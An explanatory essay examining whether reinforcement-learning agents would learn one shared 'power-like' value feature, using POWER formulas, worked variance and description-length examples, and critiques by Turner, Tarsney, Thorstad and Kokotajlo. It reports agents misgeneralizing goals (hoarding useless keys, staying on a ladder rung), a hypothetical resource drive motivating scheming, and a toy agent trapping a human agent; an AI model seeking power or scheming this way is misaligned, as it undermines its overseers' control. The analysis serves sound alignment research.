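# Which notion of simplicity would favor a single power-like value feature?

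## What is a power-like value feature, and what else could do its job?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. Training then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Developers now often train an agent on many tasks at once. NVIDIA trained one language model in 21 environments together, covering mathematics, coding, puzzles, safety and more. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from the mixture, whereas training in a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks.

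A power-like value feature is something inside a network that tracks resources or available options in every task, and that the network uses to predict reward in all of them. Power here means the ability to reach many different ends, which theorists make precise by averaging over possible goals. Money, tools, spare time and room to maneuver help in almost any task. Some people who worry about AI systems seeking power argue that if resources and options predict reward nearly everywhere, a learner may come to use one abstract quantity, roughly "how much can still be done from here", instead of a separate rule for every task. The usual reason given is that one quantity is simpler than many. The worry is that an agent might come to want resources or options for their own sake, which would give it a motive for scheming, meaning behaving well in training in order to gain power later.

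### Reward, return and value

Suppose an agent plays a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest pays a reward of 1 and uses up a key. Picking up a key pays nothing. What the agent should care about is its return, the total reward it collects from a given moment on. Researchers usually discount this total, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

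Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is one chest, three steps away. An agent holding a key can expect a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it has no key and must spend four extra steps fetching one, it can expect 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. So the key is worth about 0.25 in that situation, even though picking it up earns no reward.

A value function is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation. In modern systems it is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts a return, the agent keeps playing, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the return the agent collected. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After many rounds, the network contains intermediate quantities that nobody designed. A feature is one of these quantities that rises and falls with something in the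 situation, such as the number of keys.

One network can serve many tasks. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a single value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from numerous tasks and several kinds of robot. It takes in the robot's observations and a command in words, and estimates how many steps remain until success. A network like this would be the first place to look for a shared feature.

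### Three ways to predict return in many tasks

In the maze game, having more keys predicts a higher return. In a trading game, having more money does, and in a board game, having more free moves does.

A network could handle this with narrow predictors, one for each game:

V(maze) = a × keys, V(trading) = b × money, V(board) = c × free moves

Or it could compute a single quantity P, "resources and options available", and use it everywhere:

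V(any game) = w × P

Or it could combine the two, using P as a first guess and adding a narrow correction wherever the guess goes wrong:

V(game i) = w × P + correction(i)

Many situations would need corrections. For example, a fourth key is worthless when only three chests remain, and money is worthless on the last turn of a trading game if the score counts only goods. Discussions of the subject tend to compare one feature with many and overlook the mixture of one feature plus corrections, even though gradient descent doesn't require a pure form.

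P is also more complex than its formula suggests. The network receives pixels or text, so it must first recognize that keys are the resource in one game and free squares in another, and then put them on a common scale. If P is a weighted sum of keys, money and free moves, it contains all three narrow predictors and adds a step to combine them. P would be more interesting if the same computation produced it in every game, for instance by using the network's world model (what it already represents about how its environment works) to estimate how many different outcomes are still reachable. "One feature" can mean either the weighted sum or the shared computation, and these may not be equally simple.

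Tasks also have abstract properties in common besides resources, such as progress toward completion. The value function that Amin and colleagues trained predicts the steps left before success, and a half-folded shirt and a half-built box are both partway to being finished. A network could learn "nearly done" as its shared feature without ever representing resources in general. So even a good argument that a network will learn an abstract feature doesn't establish which one it will learn.

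### Predicting, steering and valuing

It is easy to slide from "the network represents resources" to "the network wants resources". At least two steps lie between them.

The weakest claim is that a feature predicts return. Researchers test this by probing, which means checking whether they can read the quantity off the network's internal activity. A stronger claim is that the feature steers behavior. Researchers test this by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the actions change with it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates probing from steering for models that control robots. The strongest claim, and the only one that makes the feature a goal, is that the agent values what the feature represents for its own sake, meaning that it keeps pursuing it where it no longer serves anything else.

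What an agent predicts to be valuable can differ from what steers its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that supplies the value function. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates shape the actor during training, but afterwards the actor chooses alone, and this one had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

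Other systems connect the two directly. *SeeQ* (2026) describes a robot controller in which one network proposes several actions, a learned return predictor scores each, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Any feature that changes the scores can change which action the robot takes. So whether a power-like predictor would affect behavior depends a good deal on how the developers connected it to action selection.

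Even a feature that predicts and steers may be harmless. A value function predicts return, so an accurate one has to assign high value to keys while locked chests remain. Finding a resource feature in a critic would therefore not be a sign of a desire for resources.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small model to show that a small mistake of this kind can be enough to ruin the result. An agent waits in a common state that gives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to a means, where it gets −1 for each step it stays. One more move takes it to the end, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward function is changed to give 5 at the means. Moving on then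 averages about 1.03 per step and staying gives 5, so the best policy is to stay at the means forever, which gives −1 per step under the true reward. The paper is about reward functions that developers infer from people's choices, where a useful thing can easily pass for a desired one. It does not show that a network would make the same mistake about its own value estimates.

The closest thing to a demonstration in a trained agent is Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys and was tested with the ratio reversed. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with apples and with shields that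 protect against monsters. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes picked up more shields and fewer apples than one trained on the full length.

A habit of heading for keys would produce the same behavior in these agents as valuing resources, since keys were scarce in training and the habit served the agents well. Each agent also had only one kind of resource to collect, so a narrow predictor explains the behavior as well as a power-like feature does. Telling the two apart would require training an agent in several games, then testing it with a resource from one game placed in another.

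### Where the feature would sit without a value function

Many language models trained with reinforcement learning have no separate value function. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains one, called a critic, alongside the model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that such methods have fallen out of favor for language models because an accurate critic at that scale is difficult and expensive to train. A popular replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the other two earn 0, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1, and every word of an answer gets the same score. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes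 a training stage that spans all its environments and largely follows this method.

In such a model a power-like feature could only sit inside the policy, the network that produces the words or actions. There is some reason to expect predictions of return there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, point to an idealized formula for a policy that is optimal apart from some deliberate randomness:

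log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is the expected return after that action, V(s) is the value of the situation, and τ sets the amount of randomness. In this picture, a good policy carries information about value.

In the same formula, however, anything that adds equally to the Q of every action raises V by the same amount and cancels out. For example, a player with ten keys can choose the next move without estimating what ten keys are worth. Training without a critic therefore directly pressures the network to distinguish actions that gain options from those that lose them, but only indirectly pressures it to represent how many options it has.

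Xu and colleagues found return predictors inside language models. They trained a small probe to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and the probe needed under 1% of the units in a layer. Some of the models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which used GRPO with no value model. In one of these, switching off the top 1% of units in a single layer cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off random units left accuracy near 75%. The most important units also overlapped across three sets of questions far more than expected by chance, so the predictor is partly shared between tasks.

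Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary. The chosen units overlap with units whose activity is unusually large, and silencing those might harm the model regardless of what they encode. Similar units also appeared in ordinary chat models, so reinforcement learning may not have produced them. Most importantly, the chosen units predict whether an answer will be right, and the experiments don't connect them with resources or options. The work does establish that a shared predictor of success can exist in a model that never had a critic.

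Value functions may also come back into use in another form. Shan and colleagues trained a critic that reasons in writing before it rates a partial solution from 0 to 10. In such a critic, a judgment such as "many options remain" might appear partly as text.

### Resource drives in the *AI Goals Forecast*

In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals a hypothetical advanced model, Agent-3, would end up with. One of the six hypotheses is "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals". A proxy is something that correlated with reward in training. Instrumentally convergent goals are a special case of proxies, such as knowledge, power and resources, that help with a wide range of ends. Kokotajlo considers how an AI might come to value these as ends in themselves and gives three examples. The AI might develop a drive like curiosity because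 learning is often useful, a drive to accumulate resources because having them is often useful, and something like boredom because highly repetitive situations are often traps.

Kokotajlo put the probability that this category "will feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's goals at 50%. Two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, put it at 80% and 50%. These are not probabilities of a drive for resources specifically, because the category also includes much more modest proxies, such as a fondness for making score counters go up, left over from training on video games. Several categories can feature prominently at once, so the probabilities add up to well over 100%. The same three people gave 80%, 90% and 80% to "if-else compromises", in which the AI pursues different goals in different circumstances, which sounds more like a set of narrow rules than one abstract drive.

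Kokotajlo's route to a resource drive also differs from the one under test here. In an appendix, Kokotajlo describes a model that first gathers resources because it has reasoned that they help with its assigned task. The reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and the habit of gathering remains. The drive therefore develops from a means the model already understands and uses, whereas the claim about a power-like feature concerns an earlier stage, when a network is learning to predict return.

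Kokotajlo briefly objects that instrumentally convergent goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". This objection deserves more attention than it gets there, because countless quantities go along with reward in any given set of training tasks, and "resources in general" is only one of them. A defender of the power-like feature can answer that training favors it because it takes the place of many other features. Both sides therefore appeal to the feature being a single item, one to argue that it is improbable and the other that it is probable, but neither has said how to weigh the items.

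### What "simpler" could mean

The forecast leaves this open. Kokotajlo discusses a small network that learned to head for the top-right corner of a maze, where the cheese always lay, instead of for the cheese itself. He says that the network must find some concepts "simpler" or "more salient" than others, but admits that predicting which ones is "more an art than a science". If "simpler" just means "what the network turned out to learn", then simplicity can't explain why the network learned it.

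Reward often can't distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal, so something else has to determine which one a policy learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this limit on reward. Suppose that situations which separate the two goals make up a share α of training, that rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops within ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy passes training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and does meaningfully worse on the true goal as a result. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training would find it. Appeals to simplicity are supposed to fill that gap.

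At least four measures could fill it:

- Description length is the number of bits needed to write a rule down in a fixed language.
- Parameter volume is the share of a network's possible weight settings that compute a given function to within some tolerance.
- Learning speed is how early in training gradient descent acquires a feature.
- Circuit count is how many separate circuits a network needs for the job, a circuit being the units and connections that together carry out one computation.

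These measures can disagree about the same pair of rules. The method of long multiplication fits on a card and covers every product, while a table of all products up to a thousand times a thousand fills a shelf, so the method is much simpler by description length. But a child learns that two times two is four long before mastering the method, so the first entries of the table are simpler by learning speed. We therefore can't say which is simpler without choosing a measure. Each measure also has settings, such as the description language or the mix of training tasks, and changing them can change the ranking.

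Simplicity also matters only for choosing among rules that predict about equally well. If a single shared feature predicts the return badly in half the tasks, training will push the network away from it, however simple it is.

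## When does one shared feature predict return as well as many narrow ones?

Simplicity is a reason to prefer one rule over another only when both predict about equally well. Anyone who expects a single power-like feature because it is simple must therefore first show that one feature can predict return about as well as many narrow ones.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each state pays a reward. Write V*(s) for the return that the best possible play would collect from state s under a reward function R. Then take many reward functions and average:

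POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state always gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n+1). Restricting the agent's choices lowers its POWER. For example, if it can visit the second of two states only on every other step, its POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

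All of this depends on which reward functions go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward lies in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. A network trained on twenty tasks learns only from those twenty reward functions, so "power" for that network can only mean value averaged over those tasks, which may not be what a person would call power.

### Why the average is the best single guess

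Suppose a network has to predict the return from state s without knowing which task it is in. The true values in the N tasks are v₁ to v_N, and the network makes a single guess g. Its mean squared error is:

average of (vᵢ − g)² = variance of the vᵢ + (average of the vᵢ − g)²

The guess affects only the last term, which disappears when g equals the average. The best predictor that ignores the task is therefore the average value across tasks, which is what POWER measures, apart from the two adjustments in the formula. Tasks in which s is visited more often count for more in the average. This is a good reason to take the power-like feature seriously, since ordinary training would produce something like it in any network that couldn't tell its tasks apart.

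But networks usually can tell. They see the maze or read the instruction. They also learn from the returns their own play collects, which match V* only once they play well. So it helps to split each task's value into two parts:

Vᵢ(s) = m(s) + dᵢ(s)

Here m(s) is the average over tasks, and dᵢ(s) is task i's remainder. The remainders average to zero at every state. In the maze, trading and board games, m is the shared guess and the dᵢ are the narrow corrections. If all tasks visit the same states equally often, the variance in value also splits into the variance of m across states and the average variance of the remainders. m's share of the total is the most that a feature could predict if it does not depend on the task.

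### A case small enough to work by hand

This example has four outcomes, each the goal of one task. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, with no discounting. State A can reach outcomes 1, 2 and 3, state B can reach 3 and 4, and state C can reach only 4.

| State | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
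| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Half of the twelve values are 1 and half are 0, so their variance is 1/4. The averages differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so their variance is (0.0625 + 0 + 0.0625)/3, or 1/24. Power therefore explains (1/24)/(1/4), or one sixth, of the variance in value, and the other five sixths depend on which task the agent is in.

Ranking states by power even gives the wrong order in task 4, where A has the most options and is the only state that can't reach the goal. A network could fix this by giving power a negative weight in that task, but it would then predict lower return for states with more options.

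Turner and colleagues' main theorems still hold in this example. One state's options contain a copy of another's if relabeling the outcomes makes the second set fit inside the first. A contains a copy of C because swapping outcomes 1 and 4 turns C's only outcome into one of A's. The theorem then implies that if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give A more POWER as give C more. A is better than C in three tasks out of four. But the theorem only concerns which state is better for most goals, while a predictor also needs to get the amounts right, and the one here scores only one sixth.

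The figure is also low when goals aren't all-or-nothing. With random rewards between 0 and 1, and three states that give the agent one, two and three outcomes to choose from, POWER explains about 16% of the variance in the reward per step that the agent can get.

### What would raise the share

Suppose value varies equally across states in every task, and leave aside that some tasks pay more overall. Let ρ be the average correlation between the values in two different tasks. Then:

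share explained by the average = (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

In the table ρ is −1/12, and the formula gives 3/16, slightly more than 1/6 because it ignores the differences in overall reward. With many tasks the share is close to ρ itself, so how well one shared feature fits depends on whether a state that is good for one task tends to be good for the others. Turner and colleagues cite an earlier speculation that optimal value correlates strongly across reward functions, and an earlier system that learned regularities across value functions. Their theorems don't establish how large ρ is.

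Nested options raise the share. If A could also reach outcome 4, its options would include everything B and C offer, and the share would rise from 1/6 to 2/5. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose unknown goals are modeled as randomly drawn. He proves that if one choice leaves open everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take it, though not certain to. If that choice widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power fit this second case, although he admits that treating them as useful for any end at all involves "quite a bit of idealization".

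Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that works for unknown goals can rank every pair of options. Most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. Counting relabeled options doesn't get around this. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the upper gamble with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down offers a relabeled copy of the upper gamble plus an extra one. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. If goals are random, the agent is equally likely to go either way, with or without the extra gamble.

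Big differences in power also raise the share. If we add to the table a state D in which the agent has been shut down and can reach nothing, the share doubles to 1/3. When rewards are random and the only two states are a dead end and one that leads to 99 outcomes, POWER explains about 59% of the variance. Tarsney uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the usefulness of power predicts behavior better for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A shared feature should therefore predict best where an agent can lose or gain nearly everything, as in video games where the character can die. It should predict much less well among states with middling and different sets of options.

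### What POWER looks like in a maze

Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI calculated POWER in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell or stays put. They drew the reward of each cell at random, found the best possible play for each set of rewards, and averaged the results. They trained no neural network, so their findings describe the maps rather than what a network would represent.

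In a maze, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.01, which cares almost only about the next step, had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends, with all junctions roughly equal. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. A junction at the edge therefore gives an agent high POWER for a short task but not for a long one. A network trained on both short and long tasks can't use one fixed number per cell. It would have to compute power separately for each time horizon, which takes more computation than reading off a quantity such as money held.

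Other agents complicate the calculation further. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) puts two agents with unrelated rewards in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H, which stands for a human, learns first. Agent A, which stands for a powerful AI, then learns the best response to H's fixed behavior. With γ = 0.1, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction. When the agents couldn't share a cell, the figures became 0.640 and 0.651, so H was now better off with A at the junction. H's own position was the same throughout. The differences came from where A stood and whether it could block the way, and a count of H's possessions wouldn't include either.

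The two agents' POWER also tended to move in opposite directions, even though their goals had nothing to do with each other:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

These are correlations across all joint positions. At γ = 0.99, blocking made the conflict worse because A's best positions were those from which it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. The value of being able to trap H appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. In tasks with rivals, a good power feature therefore has to count some of the rivals' options as losses and detect traps several moves ahead, which requires a world model.

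None of these experiments measures how well POWER predicts a state's value under a particular reward function. It probably often wouldn't predict it very well, because a difference in POWER of 0.027 between two positions is small when rewards range from 0 to 1. The location of the best reward would usually matter more.

The fit should also change during a task. Replying to a commenter, Harris describes an agent that wants only paperclips. It first gathers POWER in ways that would equally serve a maker of thumbtacks or pencils, then spends all of it on paperclips. Harris calls the story hypothetical and suggests testing it by plotting POWER along an agent's path. If the story is right, POWER and expected success rise together early in a task and diverge near the end, when the agent turns its resources into the result. A network could learn how far along the task is and give less weight to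 the power feature as the end approaches, but that would be another correction it had to learn.

### Resources predict return only if the agent uses them

POWER averages the return from the *best* play for each goal, so an agent that gathers resources but never uses them can have high POWER and still get nothing from them.

The model by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent gets stuck at a means, puts numbers on this. With the same ε and M as before, being at the means is worth about 97 more than being in the common state, even though it pays −1 per step, because the large reward is one move away. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function "conflates" reward and value when it is a blend of the two:

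blended reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With these numbers, staying at the means becomes the best policy under the blend once β is a little over 2%. So the means predicted return very well for an agent that moved on, but very poorly once the agent stayed.

This gives a value function some protection that a faulty reward function lacks. If a critic overrates keys and the agent starts to hoard them, returns fall, and further training on the true reward lowers the critic's estimate of what a pile of keys is worth. When the error is in the reward itself, nothing corrects it. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to maximize a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

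An environment is prone to this failure when some states give high reward but the agent can't return to them often, and others give little reward but have high value and are easy to stay in. Stores of resources are often of the second kind. The correlation between resources and return therefore depends partly on the agent's own behavior, and it can break down when that behavior changes.

### Whose goals go into the average?

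The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inference from theorems like Turner and colleagues' to predictions about AI systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs. Only the first claim matters for predicting return, but it is too weak by itself because it leaves open how much power helps.

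One of Thorstad's objections applies directly to prediction. If an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, most ways of shuffling those values among the states would favor staying on. But the agent acts on its actual values, so it will shut down. A value function trained on its task would likewise learn that shutdown is the best state, and the shuffled tasks would have no effect because it wasn't trained on them.

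This objection only partly applies to a network trained on many tasks, because the network does face a range of reward functions, and training pushes a guess made without knowing the task toward their average. But the developers choose the range. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad criticizes the theorems for assuming almost nothing about how designers pick rewards. Resources will look valuable across twenty games that all reward gathering things, but may not across twenty tasks that each reward a different finished product.

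Thorstad's "Dreamland" example illustrates another problem with counting options. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that all lead to one another but never out. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If every state gets an independent random reward, a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99, far above the 2/3 for a room with two states. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would walk into Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states doesn't predict what they will do.

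For a value network, the second answer is surely right. If no training task rewards anything in Dreamland, Dreamland's value is zero in every task, and so is its average value. Training would therefore favor a feature that tracks only the options that matter for the trained rewards, rather than options in general. The more similar the tasks are, the narrower this feature becomes.

### Twenty tasks that leave the choice open

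So far, the shared feature has mostly predicted return less accurately than the narrow ones, because the same states led to different returns in different tasks. But many training tasks have no states in common. For example, keys might appear only in a maze game and money only in a trading game.

Imagine twenty tasks, each with its own resource. Write x₁ for the amount of the first resource, x₂ for the second, and so on. In task k only the amount xₖ varies, the other nineteen are zero, and the return equals xₖ. The network sees all twenty amounts and knows which task it is in. Two rules predict the return perfectly:

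- Shared rule: value the total of all resources, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀.
- Narrow rules: in task k, value xₖ and ignore everything else.

The shared and narrow rules make the same predictions during training, since the total in task k is just xₖ. They differ once a task presents another task's resource. Suppose someone places 5 coins from the trading game in a maze where the agent holds 4 keys. The shared rule counts the coins at full value and predicts a return of 9, while the narrow rule ignores them and predicts 4.

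A network could also land somewhere in between. In general it might compute:

V(task k) = wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + wₖ,₂₀x₂₀

That makes 400 weights. Training forces the 20 that connect each task to its own resource to equal 1. The other 380 are cross-weights, each of which is the value the network gives in one task to a resource that mattered only in another. They always multiply zero in training, so the reward does not constrain them. The shared rule sets them all to 1 and the narrow rules set them all to 0, but any other values fit just as well. The cross-weights a network learns therefore depend on which kind of simplicity training favors, and different measures of simplicity may favor different values.

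The result changes if all twenty resources vary independently in every task, while task k still rewards only xₖ. The values in different tasks are then uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and the best task-blind predictor explains 1/20 of the variance, or 5%, while the narrow rules still explain all of it. Training would drive the cross-weights to zero, so a preference for simplicity would not affect which solution is learned. If coins could buy keys, however, a positive cross-weight would be correct.

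The shared rule is a weighted sum, the cruder of the two kinds of shared feature. A network that used its world model to estimate what it could still achieve would account for the fact that coins open no chests, so it would predict 4 in the maze with coins, as the narrow rule does. A cross-weight near 1 would be evidence that a network adds up resources wherever it finds them. A cross-weight near 0 could come from narrow rules or from a more careful understanding of power. Telling those apart would take a further test, such as a maze in which coins are useful.

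## Which has the shorter description?

In the twenty-task example, training leaves 380 cross-weights undetermined. One way to choose them is by description length, which favors whichever of two equally predictive rules takes fewer bits to write down. By this measure the shared rule can beat the narrow ones, but the margin is so small that changing the description language or losing a little accuracy can reverse the result.

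### Bits for the rule and bits for its errors

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No program can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice people compare the shortest descriptions they can think of.

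A two-part code also charges for a rule's mistakes. The best rule H for data D is the one with the smallest total:

total bits = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule. L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the rule. If the rule assigns an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1 takes 0 bits.

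### The language can decide the winner

Which description is shorter depends on the language. One language describes a network by listing its nonzero weights, using 9 bits to identify each one among the 400 weights. The narrow rules have 20 nonzero weights and take 180 bits, while the shared rule has 400 and takes 3,600. In an ordinary programming language, the shared rule is shorter because "add up all the amounts" is one short line, while the narrow rules also need a table of which resource goes with which task.

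A two-part code for a network also requires choosing a precision for rounding weights that aren't exactly 0 or 1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that this precision affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code.

The standard reply to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant c, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. When the data are long enough, c hardly matters. But the theorem is little help in choosing between two fixed rules whose lengths differ by tens of bits. The gap in the twenty-task example will be about 61 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter is usually far longer. Grünwald warns that with small samples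 the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for one given sequence, the difference between the complexities on two machines "can be literally anything".

The problem also isn't guaranteed to disappear in the long run for a neural network. Solomonoff prediction, the theorists' ideal, averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Its defenders say that different languages eventually lead to the same predictions, and that computable methods can approximate the ideal, which is itself uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior. A network is at best a computable approximation, so only the second reply could apply to it.

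No language can make every description short, however. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A language with a very short name for "resources in general" uses a code that another concept could have had. So anyone who claims that a power-like feature is simple needs to argue that the network's own language gives it one of the few short codes.

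### Scoring the twenty tasks

Suppose the language is an ordinary programming language, and you can't tell from a task which resource matters in it. One line can still express all twenty narrow rules, "look up this task's resource in the table and value the amount", and nearly all the length is in the table. Twenty resources can be matched with twenty tasks in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so specifying the right matching takes log₂(20!) bits, about 61.

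The shared rule needs no table, but it does need a definition of what to add up. It is shorter only if that definition costs less than the matching:

| Number of tasks | Bits for the matching | Bits per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 61 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 525 | 5.2 |

A definition that covers every task stays the same length however many tasks there are, whereas the length of the matching grows somewhat faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, even a long definition is shorter than the matching. For an agent trained on five games, though, replacing the matching with a definition would save at most 7 bits, which is less than one character of text.

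The length of the definition depends on the network's other inputs. If the network receives only twenty resource amounts, "add all the inputs" is a very short description. But real tasks include many things that aren't resources. Suppose 20 of 100 possible kinds of object are resources. Specifying which 20 takes about 69 bits. The narrow rules have to specify the 20 and also match them to tasks, which takes about 130 bits. A shared rule that works from a list is therefore still about 61 bits shorter.

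To beat that list, an abstract definition such as "whatever widens the range of outcomes the agent can still reach" would have to fit into 69 bits, or fewer than nine characters. Turner and colleagues' formula for POWER is much longer than that once we include the best play for each goal and the average over goals. So for a learner that starts from nothing, description length favors a weighted sum of listed resources, which is a cruder shared feature, over anything that could properly be called power. The abstract definition would have to replace a great many more resources before it gave the shorter description.

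The rule "take the largest amount" also needs no table. It fits the training data as well as the total does, because only one amount is above zero in each task. In the maze with 4 keys and 5 coins, it predicts a return of 5, while the total predicts 9 and the narrow rules predict 4. The two task-blind rules are about equally short, so even where description length favors them over the narrow rules, it doesn't determine what the network will do with a resource from another task.

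Assuming an arbitrary matching also unfairly favors the shared rule, because the input often reveals the matching. An instruction such as "collect keys to open the chests" names the resource, and a network that can read may follow the rule "value what the instruction names". This rule makes the same predictions as the twenty narrow ones but needs no table. For agents that receive their tasks in words, the 61 bits may shrink to almost nothing.

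### What a small error costs

Both rules predict perfectly in the example, so the gap in total description length stays the same however much data arrives. Any difference in accuracy would change the gap as data accumulates, because the rule is counted once while prediction errors add bits at every observation. If the shared rule needs 0.001 more bits per observation to encode the data, its 61-bit advantage is gone after 61,000 observations.

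An error of 0.001 bits is tiny. Suppose that returns scatter around their true average with standard deviation σ, in the usual bell curve, and that a rule's prediction is off by δ. The extra cost is:

δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits per observation

This comes to 0.001 bits when δ is a little under 4% of σ. Ten thousand hours of robot demonstrations, less than Amin and colleagues used, contain 36 million observations at one per second, so an extra 0.001 bits for each would add 36,000 bits. The real increase would be smaller because neighboring moments in a demonstration are much alike, but it would have to be smaller by a factor of nearly 600 to preserve a 61-bit advantage.

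The learner can still keep the shared feature and add corrections to it. Suppose it takes 30 bits to encode the correction that spare keys are worthless once there are more keys than chests. If this situation comes up once in a thousand observations, and the correction saves 1 bit each time, it shortens the total description after 30,000 observations. Rarer exceptions need more observations. With enough data, a learner that minimized description length would therefore end up with a shared first guess plus many narrow corrections.

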